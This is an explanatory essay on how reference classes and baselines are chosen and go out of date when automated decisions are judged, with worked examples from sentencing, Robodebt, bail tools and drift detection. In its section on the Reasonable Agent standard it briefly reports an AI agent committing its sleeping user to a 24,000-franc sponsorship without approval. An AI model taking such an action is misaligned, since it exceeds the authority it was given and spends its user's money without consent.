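In the 1990s, an American court had to decide whether a man could spend years in prison because of what other people had done. In December 1991, customs officers at New York's JFK airport arrested Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons of heroin before flying in from Nigeria. A jury convicted him over that trip alone, but the federal sentencing guidelines tied the prison term to the total quantity of drugs, including drugs from uncharged conduct. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips, but there was no record of what he had carried on them.

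In *United States v. Shonubi*, Newman (1997) recounts that the trial judge, Weinstein, at first estimated the total quantity of heroin by multiplying the 427.4 grams from the balloons by eight, the number of smuggling trips. The total of 3,419.2 grams raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188, and he imposed 151. The appeal court set the sentence aside because the law required "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or testimony.

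At the second hearing, Weinstein had figures for 117 other Nigerian couriers whom officers had caught at JFK with swallowed heroin during the period of Shonubi's eight trips. They had carried a mean of 432.1 grams and a median of 414.5. The government's statistician used a computer to draw seven of these loads at random and add them up, and repeated this 100,000 times. He concluded that there was a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams in total on his earlier trips. Weinstein settled on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With an increase for obstructing justice, which the appeal court had ordered, the sentence again came to 151 months.

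Unlike Shonubi on his earlier trips, all 117 couriers were caught. If a heavier load makes a courier easier to catch, their average load overstates what successful couriers carry. Weinstein had asked his fellow judges how likely they thought this was. One of the court's experts, after filling 103 balloons with powdered sugar, concluded that couriers learn to carry more with practice. If so, beginners would be the better reference class for Shonubi's first trips. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001) discuss the case in *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*, stressing that the right class is hard to establish and that statistics are only weakly connected to what one person chose to do.

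But the choice of class mattered less than the dispute suggests. To reach 1,000 grams in total, Shonubi needed to have averaged only 82 grams on the seven earlier trips, less than a fifth of his last load. To reach 3,000, he needed to have averaged 368. Any class with an average between those two figures puts the total in Weinstein's range, and it is hard to think of a plausible class of heroin couriers with an average below 82 grams. The upper limit is more sensitive to the choice of class, because the average of the 117 would have taken the total past 3,000 grams. A reviewer can check an automated decision in the same way, by working out how different a rival group's figure would have to be to change the result and then looking for a plausible group that differs by that much.

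The appeal court set the sentence aside again in 1997 and ordered a new one based on the 427.4 grams and the obstruction of justice. Newman, writing for the court, accepted that the other couriers' records "arguably provided some basis for an estimate". But this estimate would be used to set a punishment, and the guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as a conviction, so he wanted evidence of what Shonubi himself had done. Even the 427.4 grams was an estimate, since a chemist had analysed four of the balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Newman let it stand because Shonubi had not objected and it was based on Shonubi's own balloons. The ruling is about which estimates can justify punishment, so a customs officer deciding whom to question could still reasonably have used the 117 other couriers' records.

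### When a system makes thousands of predictions

Automated systems usually judge many people, which Roth and Tolbert argue makes the problem easier. They call a model consistent with a group if its average prediction for the group matches the share of people in it who had the predicted outcome, within a small error *ε*. Two models can both be consistent with every group anyone has thought to check and still give very different predictions for many people. Those people then form another group to check, and their outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong.

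Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether patients will need to return within 12 weeks. The models mostly agree, but for 1,000 patients one predicts an average risk of 30% and the other 12%. Twelve weeks later, 13% of these patients have returned. Chance would account for an error of about one percentage point, so the hospital can reject the 30% and lower that model's predictions for these patients. It can repeat this until the models no longer disagree widely about many patients. A hospital can therefore never be left with two equally well-supported models that differ substantially for a large share of its patients.

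The method needs enough outcomes. If the models disagree about only 20 patients, the hospital will learn little. If the hospital sends nurses to visit patients with high predictions, the visits may prevent some returns and make a correct prediction look too high. The groups also have to include everyone the hospital will apply the model to. For example, an arrest prediction developed on one generation can fail for younger people.

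Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the problem remains for an individual. Someone reviewing a contested prediction can still check how well the model did on the groups the person belongs to. A persistent error in one of those groups is a reason to distrust the baseline, even if nobody can say what the person's own probability was.

### Annual income in a fortnightly test

A baseline can also use the wrong unit, even if it comes from the right person and is up to date. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for overpaid welfare recipients, made this mistake on a very large scale. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The scheme divided these totals by the number of fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

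Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing in the second, for a total of A$26,000. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so their honest reports of no income in the second half seem false.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The person claims nothing while working and correctly receives A$550 in each of the 13 fortnights without pay. An income of A$1,000 would have reduced the benefit to A$125, so the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of those fortnights and bills the person A$5,525, although they owe nothing.

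Crediting the person for the working half of the year would not fix the error from averaging. Under these rules the correct entitlement is A$550 in half the fortnights and nothing in the others, an average of A$275, while the entitlement at the average income is A$125. The two differ because the benefit stops falling once it reaches zero, so high earnings in one fortnight do not cancel out low earnings in another. Averaging would do no harm if everyone earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people receive benefits because their work is irregular.

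Accurate annual totals could still produce the error, so more recent tax data would not have prevented it. The scheme needed payslips or bank records. In 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged figure could not establish that a debt existed. A reviewer can detect this kind of mismatch without outcome data by writing the rule's unit next to the data's unit.

### Patients with no earlier result

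If a patient has no result from the past year, the kidney alert can only warn that a high creatinine may mean either acute kidney injury or chronic kidney disease. Wong, Casula and colleagues, in *Distinguishing AKI from CKD* (2026), followed 3,464 adults who received this warning at Leicester's hospitals in 2019 and used later blood tests to work out which condition they had. They classed 8.5% as probable acute injury and 59.4% as probable chronic disease. The remaining 32.0% had no follow-up test.

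Because of the missing tests, the true share could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the untested patients had an acute injury, to 40.5%, if all of them did. The untested patients' survival suggests the lower end, because 89% were alive after a year, compared with 88% of those with probable chronic disease and 72% of those with probable acute injury. Wong and colleagues conclude that the algorithm probably misses few acute injuries this way, and that the larger failure is that a third of patients received no second test.

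A hospital could replace the missing personal baseline with a group rate, but it would then have to choose the group. Of the patients with probable acute injury, 56% were in hospital when the warning appeared, compared with 15% of those with probable chronic disease. These figures imply that, among patients who had a second test, about 35% of those in hospital and 7% of those outside had a probable acute injury. The overall figure of 12.5% fits neither group well. Knowing whether a patient is in hospital therefore helps a doctor decide how soon to repeat the test, but it cannot show whether that patient's creatinine has risen.

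The researchers also extended the search for earlier results from 365 to 426 days, but at most 2% of patients changed category. The patients needed a new measurement, which changing the software could not provide.

### The reasonable person and the average driver

Judging the decision-maker also requires a comparison, and for people the law usually supplies one. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, the default test in negligence is reasonable care, meaning what a reasonably prudent person would have done. But a statute can define carelessness for particular situations, and some activities have a stricter or more lenient standard.

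Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI developers should aim for the standard that courts apply to people. AI systems increasingly work in areas where human conduct has set the norm, and courts have long experience of judging that conduct in context. The standard concerns the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as the number, because a mistake that other people can understand and work around does less harm than a bizarre one. It also doesn't excuse people whose best efforts are inadequate. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man ignored a neighbour's warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard, and the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person. Rane sees no reason to treat an erratic AI model and the people responsible for it more leniently.

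The most serious objection to the human standard is that a machine's abilities differ from a person's. Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that the standard is too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. The standard is also hard to apply to tasks that people can't do, such as comparing a card payment with thousands of others in a fraction of a second. Selbst (2020) notes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that what counts as reasonable care usually becomes settled as a technology becomes familiar, which gives little guidance to people who have to judge it before then.

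People also often replace the reasonable person with the average one, which Rane warns against. The average driver sometimes texts at the wheel, which a reasonable driver would not do. Koopman (2024), an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, raises the related question of which human driver these cars should outperform. In the American figures he presents, 28% of road deaths involve driving under the influence, a 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times as safely as a 16-year-old, and deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between states. A self-driving car could therefore be called "safer than a human" even if it outperformed only drunk or inexperienced drivers in old cars.

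### Other algorithms, or everyone together

Comparing an algorithm with other algorithms avoids the mismatch in abilities. Competing products can have similar sensors and data, so a product that does much worse probably has a fault that its maker could have avoided. Diamantis objects that many fields have too few algorithms to establish a meaningful baseline. Even where there are enough, they may all share the same fault. An American court recognised a similar danger in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held that an entire industry can lag behind what prudence requires.

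Diamantis proposes to pool humans and machines. Under his standard, an algorithm is negligent if it causes injuries more often than everyone engaged in the same activity, human and AI combined. If people cause *h* injuries per million miles, AI causes *a*, and AI drives a share *s* of all miles, the pooled rate is

*R* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*.

Suppose people cause 4 injuries per million miles and AI causes 1. When AI drives 5% of the miles, the pooled rate is 3.85, and an algorithm that causes 3 injuries per million miles passes. When AI drives 50%, the pooled rate is 2.5 and the same algorithm fails. The result changes when AI drives a third of the miles.

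| Comparison group | Injuries per million miles | Algorithm with a rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 4 | passes |
| Human drivers, without injuries involving alcohol | 2.88 | fails |
| AI drivers | 1 | fails |
| Everyone, with AI driving 5% of miles | 3.85 | passes |
| Everyone, with AI driving 50% of miles | 2.5 | fails |

The second row is the invented rate with Koopman's 28% applied, assuming that drunk drivers account for very few miles. Removing drunk drivers matters more than adding the first AI cars.

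Diamantis sees three advantages in pooling. It provides a baseline even when there are few algorithms, it becomes stricter as they improve, and it encourages firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall. The last claim depends on whose miles a new algorithm replaces. The algorithm with a rate of 3 causes one fewer injury for every million miles it takes over from people, but two more for every million it takes over from other AI. When AI drives half of all miles, the algorithm fails the pooled standard in both situations, so the standard could keep a useful product off the road in a town where everyone still drives. The claim holds exactly only if new algorithms replace human and AI driving in proportion to their shares.

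The phrase "same type of conduct" also raises a reference class problem. If people cause 2 injuries per million miles on motorways and 6 in cities, and drive equally far on both, their average is 4. An algorithm that drives only on motorways and causes 3 injuries per million miles would pass if compared with that average, even though it causes 50% more injuries per mile than people do on motorways.

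The rates are also difficult to measure. An algorithm that has caused three injuries in its first million miles may have a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 injuries per million miles. It would have to drive roughly 16 million miles before a rate of 3 could be clearly distinguished from 3.85. Waymo says its driverless taxis already make roads safer, but Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, concludes that we don't know. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, argues that certainty may never be possible and that regulation should therefore be able to change as the technology does.

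The main objection to the pooled rate, for someone reviewing single decisions, is that it does not address them. In Corporate Crime Reporter's 2024 interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis was asked whether a firm would escape liability even if its car malfunctioned and killed someone. He said yes, provided the AI caused fewer accidents than the current baseline. That rule may be a defensible way to encourage safer products, but a car that fails to stop for a fire engine in plain view has made an unreasonable decision, however well it drives elsewhere. We would say the same of a human driver with a thirty-year record of safe driving. Koopman lists avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk from one group to another, such as from passengers to pedestrians, as requirements separate from being safer on average.

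### Which date's rate applies

Because the pooled rate falls as AI spreads, a verdict under Diamantis's standard can depend on which date's pooled rate the court uses. Suppose a firm releases an algorithm with a rate of 3 when AI drives 5% of all miles. The algorithm injures someone when the share is 50%, and a court hears the case when the share is 80% and the pooled rate has fallen to 1.6. The algorithm passes if the court uses the pooled rate at release, but fails if it uses the rate at the time of the injury or the hearing.

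The rate at the time of the hearing is the easiest to reject, because using it would mean judging the firm with hindsight. English courts also avoid hindsight when they review public authorities. *Wednesbury Unreasonableness* (Perry, 2023) cites a parole panel whose decision to release a prisoner counted as reasonable because the panel learned only afterwards that he had been smuggling steroids and alcohol into the prison.

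Choosing between the rate at release and the rate at the time of the injury is harder. The rate at release is what the firm could have known when it decided to sell the product, but if that were the only test, the firm could leave ageing software on the road for decades. A firm that can update or withdraw its software effectively decides every month to keep it running, and the later rate is relevant to that decision. The fairest rule is probably to use the latest rate published early enough before the injury to give the firm a reasonable time to respond. If an update takes three months, a firm would have to meet a new rate three months after regulators publish it. A buyer who can neither update the software nor see the figures should not have to meet the new rate.

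### The Reasonable Agent standard

Injury rates are of little use for judging AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email and payment services. Their tasks vary too much for a measure like accidents per mile. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes judging how the developer built the agent. In one of its examples, taken from the *New York Times*, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to sleep. By morning the agent had agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the goal without seeing the steps the agent would take to reach it.

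Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, developers have to provide four things:

- a confirmation step before any action that is irreversible, affects other people or has significant financial or legal consequences;
- information about sources and uncertainty whenever someone might rely on the agent's advice;
- regular checks during a long task that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for;
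- tamper-evident logs of instructions, approvals and actions.

Yao bases these on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what people need in order to act together, such as plans that fit with one another and shared knowledge of what each is doing. The practical argument for the standard is that a court can verify it. Judges and juries only have to establish whether the developer built in the required features, not evaluate a neural network's output. If the logs are missing, the court can hold that against whoever controlled them. In the Davos case, the court would look for a spending limit or a request for approval before the agent committed the money.

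Yao admits that the checks during a task are burdensome and imperfect, and asks only for effort in proportion to the risk. But a decision can have all four features and still be unreasonable. A system like Robodebt could cite the tax office as its source, log every calculation and ask an official to approve each debt, and still divide annual income by 26. The official would see only a figure, its source and a button to approve it. Stating a level of uncertainty would not necessarily help, because the annual figure itself may be certain and the error is in the choice of unit. Some decisions, such as when a car has to brake, also leave no time for confirmation.

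The standard is therefore better at establishing who is responsible than whether the agent used an appropriate baseline. A developer could help with the second by including the baseline in the request for approval. An official asked to approve a debt of A$5,525 has nothing to check unless the request also states the assumption behind it, such as equal earnings in all 26 fortnights. Seeing that assumption might prompt the official to ask for a payslip.

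### The existing process as a baseline

Organisations that replace people with software often use a simpler test, which is whether the software does at least as well as the current process. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) offer a method for this. They define marginal risk as the new system's risk minus the old one's, and argue that evaluators can estimate the difference without knowing the correct answer in each case. They give four reasons why correct answers are often missing. Nobody can know whether a defendant in custody would have offended if released. A supplier's quality may take years to emerge. Paying several experts to spend hours on every file is too expensive. Organisations also sometimes prefer not to measure how well their staff perform.

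Chen and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of the old process as a baseline. People accept its risks because it follows established practice and has caused no major failure, yet those risks are "rarely quantified or formally assessed". An organisation may then reject good software for failing to match a standard its own staff never met, or accept bad software because it reproduces their mistakes.

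Checking only the cases where two decision-makers disagree can show which one makes more mistakes, but not how many each makes. Suppose a human panel and an AI system each decide whether to fund 1,000 applications, and they disagree on 100. Because the decision is yes or no, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If experts examine those 100 and side with the panel in 60, the AI makes 20 more mistakes than the panel. This holds whatever happened in the other 900 cases, which supports the view of Chen and colleagues that a difference is easier to measure than an absolute risk. But if the panel and the AI are both wrong in 9 of the 900, their error rates are 4.9% and 6.9%. If they are both wrong in 300, the rates are 34% and 36%, and the high error rate of both is a much bigger problem for the organisation than the choice between them.

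This calculation still requires someone to find the right answer in 100 cases. Where that is impossible, Chen and colleagues suggest indirect measures, including whether a system gives the same answer when evaluators repeat or rephrase a question. They treat a more consistent system as less risky. Consistency is useful, but evaluators learn little from it about the baseline. This measure would have rated Robodebt's averaging above a conscientious official who examined payslips, because the averaging gave the same result every time anyone ran it, while the official might occasionally have made a mistake.

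An organisation should therefore have experts examine a random sample of the cases on which people and software agree, as well as those on which they differ. In the example, examining 50 of the 900 would be enough to tell a shared error rate of 1% from one of 33%. The experts need to do this while the panel and the software are still deciding the same cases, because there will be no new disagreements to examine once the software has replaced the panel.

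## How a baseline becomes outdated, and how to detect it

A baseline is outdated when it once suited a case but no longer does, regardless of its age. The bank's record of its customer's spending in Leeds became outdated the day she moved to Lisbon, even if it included a payment from that morning. A ten-year-old baseline may still describe a neighbour well if he has used the same three shops the whole time.

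Organisations often set an age limit anyway, such as the 365 days in the kidney alert, because software can check a value's date but not whether the value still holds. The limit is a guess about how fast things change. A reviewer who finds an old baseline should therefore ask what has changed since, but age alone does not show that the decision was wrong. A single fact, such as an address, becomes outdated when a new one replaces it. A baseline computed from many cases usually becomes outdated through *drift*, a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between those data and the outcome. Drift can be so gradual that it has no clear starting date.

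### Three kinds of change

Let *X* stand for what a system knows about a case and *Y* for the outcome it predicts. P(*X*) is then the distribution of the inputs, P(*Y*) is the overall frequency of the outcome, and P(*Y*|*X*) is the frequency of the outcome among cases with particular inputs. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard classification:

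- in *covariate shift*, also called virtual drift, P(*X*) changes and P(*Y*|*X*) does not;
- in *prior probability shift*, P(*Y*) changes, but each outcome still goes with the same inputs, so P(*X*|*Y*) does not change;
- in *concept shift*, also called real drift, the relation P(*Y*|*X*) itself changes, even if the inputs look the same as before.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments a day, 1,000 of them abroad. Fraud accounts for 8% of the payments abroad and 1% of those at home, and the bank holds any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud.

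| What happens | Payments abroad | Frauds in total | Risk abroad | Risk at home | Should the bank hold payments abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1,000 | 170 | 8% | 1% | no |
| Customers travel more (inputs) | 2,000 | 240 | 8% | 1% | no |
| Fraud doubles everywhere (frequency) | 1,064 | 340 | 15% | 2% | yes |
| Thieves shift their activity abroad (relation) | 1,000 | 170 | 12% | 0.6% | yes |

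A filter that still uses 8% as the fraud risk of a payment abroad makes the right decisions when customers travel more, although the bank sees 70 more frauds a day and may blame the filter. It makes the wrong decisions when fraud doubles, because twice as many frauds among roughly the same number of honest payments abroad raise the risk of each payment to 15%. A change in P(*Y*) therefore normally changes P(*Y*|*X*) too. The filter is also wrong when thieves shift their activity abroad, even though the daily totals of payments and frauds stay the same.

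Medicine has examples of both harmful kinds. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that a patient with the same symptoms can be more likely to have a disease during a pandemic. It also describes a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

A wrong decision based on an outdated baseline is unreasonable only if checking whether the baseline was still accurate would have been worth the effort at the time.

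*Shift Happens* (2021) points out that changes in the inputs can hurt a classifier that is less than optimal, and most classifiers are. Suppose the bank's 8% is an average of 500 payments by tourists, with a risk of 14%, and 500 by customers living abroad, with a risk of 2%. If the mix changes to 100 and 900, the average risk falls to 3.2%. Someone who records only the country of each payment will conclude that the relation between the inputs and the risk has changed, while someone who also records where customers live will see that only the inputs have changed.

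Whether a baseline becomes outdated also depends on the type of model. According to *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), a change in inputs alone can require a new linear regression but not a new decision tree. A straight line fitted to a curved relation depends on which part of the curve the data came from, whereas a tree can fit each part separately. If the baseline is a summary of past inputs, such as a customer's usual spending, any lasting change in those inputs makes it outdated.

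### The Chicago birth cohorts

The relation between a person's background and their chance of arrest can change a great deal in about ten years. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, using data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They built models only from data on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether police would arrest someone between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s and compared the predictions with Illinois arrest records up to 2020.

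One model used six familiar risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. Another used 35 features, including neighbourhood details. To test each model, the researchers fitted a line through the origin relating actual arrests to predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average. The slopes were 0.97 and 0.99 for the older group and much lower for the younger group.

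| Model | Slope for the younger group | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six risk factors | 0.53 | 89% |
| 35 features | 0.64 | 56% |
| Six risk factors and arrest at 17 or 18 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 35 features and arrest at 17 or 18 | 0.74 | 35% |

The overprediction is 1 divided by the slope, minus 1. A slope of 0.53 therefore means an overprediction of about 89%, so a younger person with a predicted risk of 40% had a real risk of about 21%. The two models that include an earlier arrest predict arrest between the ages of 19 and 24. Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* quotes the sociologist Robert Sampson, one of the researchers, as saying "nearly 90 percent", while his later essay says "more than 50%". Both figures fit the study because they match different models.

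Adding predictors reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers also tried poverty, home ownership and other census figures for the neighbourhood at three ages, but these brought no improvement. They got nearly identical results when they left out drug arrests, in case changes in drug policing explained the gap. The models overpredicted within each of the three racial groups and among people with very low self-control.

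Comparing a model fitted to the older group with one fitted to the younger shows why. The intercept, which sets the general level of risk, fell from −0.770 to −1.696. For a person whose other terms sum to zero, that alone lowers the risk from 32% to 15%. Some risk factors also changed. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher one in the younger, and having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor. The coefficients for being male and for low self-control hardly changed. A model can learn from data on older people how poverty and arrest were related in their youth, but not how the two would be related ten years later, however detailed the data on each person.

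The models' ability to rank people declined less than the accuracy of their risk estimates. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person whom police later arrested than to a randomly chosen person whom they did not arrest. For the 35-feature model, this measure fell only from 0.730 to 0.712, so someone who checked it alone would have missed a 56% overprediction.

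The ranking of individuals may still have changed considerably. Montana and colleagues ranked the younger people with models fitted to each group, and on average only 53% of those in one model's top quarter were also in the other's. Different models fitted to the older group overlapped much more, by 65% to 98%, so the researchers attribute the lower overlap between groups to social change. But the models fitted to the older group all used data from the same people. Models fitted to different samples would overlap less even if society had not changed, so part of the difference may be chance.

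The study sampled the general population of one city, Chicago, rather than defendants. It also covers a period when major types of arrest there fell by at least two-thirds. An earlier analysis attributed the difference between the groups about equally to changes in behaviour and in policing. Many of these trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a model built on recent data could underpredict. The relation can shift in other settings too, but the size and direction of the shift have to be measured each time.

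### Bail tools and the reforms around them

American courts use similar models to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Sampson (2026) warns against "timeless rules for predicting risk" and notes that criminal records also inform decisions about jobs, tenancies and professional licences. In an essay for Vital City, he criticises New York City for using pretrial tools that had not changed for nearly two decades. According to Montana and colleagues, the city's Criminal Justice Agency developed its tool in 2003 and used it without an update until 2020.

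Seventeen years without an update is a strong reason to compare a tool's predictions with outcomes, but we can't tell from the tool's age how large its error is. We also can't apply the 89% from Chicago to New York, because New York's tool predicted whether defendants would miss a court date, not whether police would arrest them.

A much newer tool can also be outdated. In *Danger Ahead*, a draft article from March 2018, Koepke and Robinson argue that bail reform itself undermines the data behind bail tools. Officials adopt text reminders, supervised release and other measures so that fewer defendants miss court or commit new offences, but the tools were built on data from defendants who had none of this help. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions". In a New York experiment, informative text messages reduced missed court dates by 26%. If a tool built on older data gives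 a defendant a 30% chance of missing court, the chance with such messages is about 22%, assuming they work equally well for everyone. A court that detains people above 25% would then detain this defendant even though the messages had already lowered the risk below that threshold.

Time in jail can also distort the data. Koepke and Robinson cite research from Harris County, Texas, which found that detention before trial increases later offending. If most defendants in the old data spent some days in jail before their release, the tool will overstate the risk for people a reformed court releases immediately.

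Their main evidence is from Colorado, which introduced a revised assessment tool in October 2012 and passed a major bail reform seven months later. The tool sorts defendants into four categories. Here is how its forecasts of missed court dates compared with the actual results in Denver:

| Category | Forecast | Denver, 2013 | Denver, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 11% | 14% |
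| 3 | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 (highest risk) | 49% | 20% | 23% |

The 49% forecast for the highest category was more than twice the actual rate, but the reform may not be the reason. The designers expected 8% of defendants to fall into category 4, but in Denver 22% already did in 2012, before the reform. Koepke and Robinson say the cause is unclear. Denver's defendants, or its way of scoring them, may have differed from those in the rest of the state, and a larger top category would probably include lower-risk people. The courts also observed outcomes only for defendants they released, who may have been the safer ones in each category. Whatever the cause, the forecast was wrong for a judge in Denver, and a year of local outcomes was enough to show it.

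### The case for keeping the tools

Neither group of critics wants to abolish prediction. Koepke and Robinson write that prediction with tracked outcomes and updated models is "not necessarily objectionable". Montana and colleagues point out that the alternative is human judgment, and a judge who began work during a crime wave may also overestimate risk decades later. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. A court can measure and correct a tool's overprediction more easily than a judge's because the tool produces a number for every case.

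The simplest update is to recalibrate. A court groups released defendants by score, calculates what percentage of each group missed court after the reform, and replaces the old percentages with the new ones. In Denver, the figure for category 4 would change from 49% to about 23%. Judges could then release more people in that category without accepting more risk than they had intended.

Recalibration corrects the level of risk but not the order in which the tool ranks people. If the meaning of the risk factors has changed, as it did in Chicago, someone has to refit the model. Montana and colleagues suggest giving recent cases more weight in the refit. If the weight halves every two years, for example, a six-year-old case counts one-eighth as much as a new one. Giving recent cases more weight makes the model more current but reduces the effective number of cases, the same trade-off as between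 narrow and broad groups.

An update can also be outdated from the start. Koepke and Robinson report that New York's agency announced in 2017 that it would build its next tool on data from 2009 to 2015, which predated the city's expansion of supervised release to all its boroughs in March 2016. Longer forecasts require older data. A model that predicts arrest between ages 17 and 24 can only learn from people who have already turned 24, and who therefore turned 17 at least seven years ago. A bail tool needs outcomes only up to the trial, so a court has little excuse for leaving it unchanged for years.

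### Measuring a change in the inputs

Lenders face the same delay on a smaller scale. If a bank accepts 100 borrowers with an average predicted risk of 5%, it must wait a year to see whether about five of them default. In the meantime, it can check whether its borrowers still resemble the people in the data used to build its model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the *population stability index* as something of an industry standard for this check.

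To compute it, the bank first divides a feature such as income into bands and records the share *e* of people in each band when it built the model. It then finds the share *a* of recent applicants in each band and adds up

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

over all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 80% of the original borrowers had high incomes and 20% had low ones, and the shares are now 60% and 40%. The high band contributes −0.2 × ln(0.75), or 0.058, and the low band contributes 0.2 × ln(2), or 0.139. The index is therefore about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one, so the bank should look into the reason.

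A high index does not mean that the bank's decisions are wrong. If 2% of high-income borrowers and 8% of low-income borrowers still default, and the model uses these rates, it is as accurate for each borrower as before. The bank's average risk has risen from 3.2% to 4.4%, which matters for its reserves but not for whether it judged an applicant correctly. The index can also be zero when the decisions are badly wrong. If the shares of high-income and low-income borrowers stay at 80% and 20% while defaults among high earners rise from 2% to 6%, the index stays at zero because its formula does not include outcomes.

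Even when the index detects a problem, someone has to find the cause. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, each person gains an enquiry, and those who already had two now look risky. The bank then needs to change how it counts enquiries, not whom it lends to. Checking only the average predicted risk isn't enough, because a shift in one feature can raise it while a shift in another lowers it by the same amount, so each feature has to be checked.

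The rule of thumb also doesn't adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed, the index still averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of recent applicants. With ten bands and 100 applicants, that average is about 0.09, so the index will often exceed 0.1 by chance even when the population is stable. With 10,000 applicants it is about 0.0009, and even an index of 0.02 would be clear evidence of a change, though perhaps one too small to matter.

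### Testing the relation itself

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that without outcomes, nobody can detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes. With outcomes, the comparison is often easy. Among 100 young Chicagoans with a predicted risk of 40%, we would expect about 40 arrests, and chance would rarely move the total by more than 10. At the actual rate there would have been about 21, but detecting this gap meant waiting for the results.

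Errors can increase because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or because there are more difficult cases. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, proposes a way to distinguish these causes. The method pools old and recent cases and trains two classifiers to predict which period each case came from, one using only the inputs and the other using the outcomes as well. The inputs have changed if the first classifier can predict the period, and the relation has changed if the second predicts it more accurately than the first. When the old and recent inputs hardly overlap, the method cannot compare the relation across periods and reports that more data are needed.

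Oda tested this on simulated streams of 20,000 cases, with any change occurring halfway through. A detector that looked only at inputs missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Detectors that counted errors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Such alarms would normally prompt someone to retrain the model, which in one test used 2,000 cases with known outcomes and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda's method made no mistakes in 40 runs, although with so few runs its true error rate could be as high as 9%. It was slower than some rivals, and when outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, it detected changes in the relation that much later. The results come from a single-author preprint and mostly from artificial data, so they support the distinction between the two kinds of change better than they support the method.

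### Control charts

Many systems do not predict an outcome at all. They watch one number, such as a waiting time or a temperature, and raise an alarm when it looks unusual. The *control chart* is a standard way to do this. It shows readings in time order, with a line at their mean and a limit on either side. For single readings, the limits are

mean ± 2.66 × mean moving range,

where a moving range is the difference between one reading and the next, ignoring its sign.

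For example, the readings 99, 105, 97, 102, 96 and 101 have a mean of 100. The differences between consecutive readings are 6, 8, 5, 6 and 5, which average 6. The limits are therefore 100 ± 16, or 84 and 116, so a reading of 120 triggers an alarm. Six readings are too few for a real chart, for which NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* recommends at least 20.

The factor 2.66 places the limits about three standard deviations from the mean. In random data with a bell-shaped distribution, neighbouring readings differ on average by 1.128 standard deviations, and 3 divided by 1.128 is 2.66. With these limits, a stable process triggers a false alarm about once in 370 readings.

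Calculating the standard deviation directly from all the readings can hide the change the chart should reveal. Suppose the process runs at 100 for 20 readings and then at 114 for another 20. The jump increases the overall standard deviation from about 5.3 to 8.8, which gives limits of roughly 81 and 133, so wide that almost no reading at either level will cross them. The jump affects only one of the 39 moving ranges, so limits based on those are much narrower, at about 90 and 124. Charts also have rules about runs, such as seven readings in a row above the mean, to catch changes too small to cross a limit.

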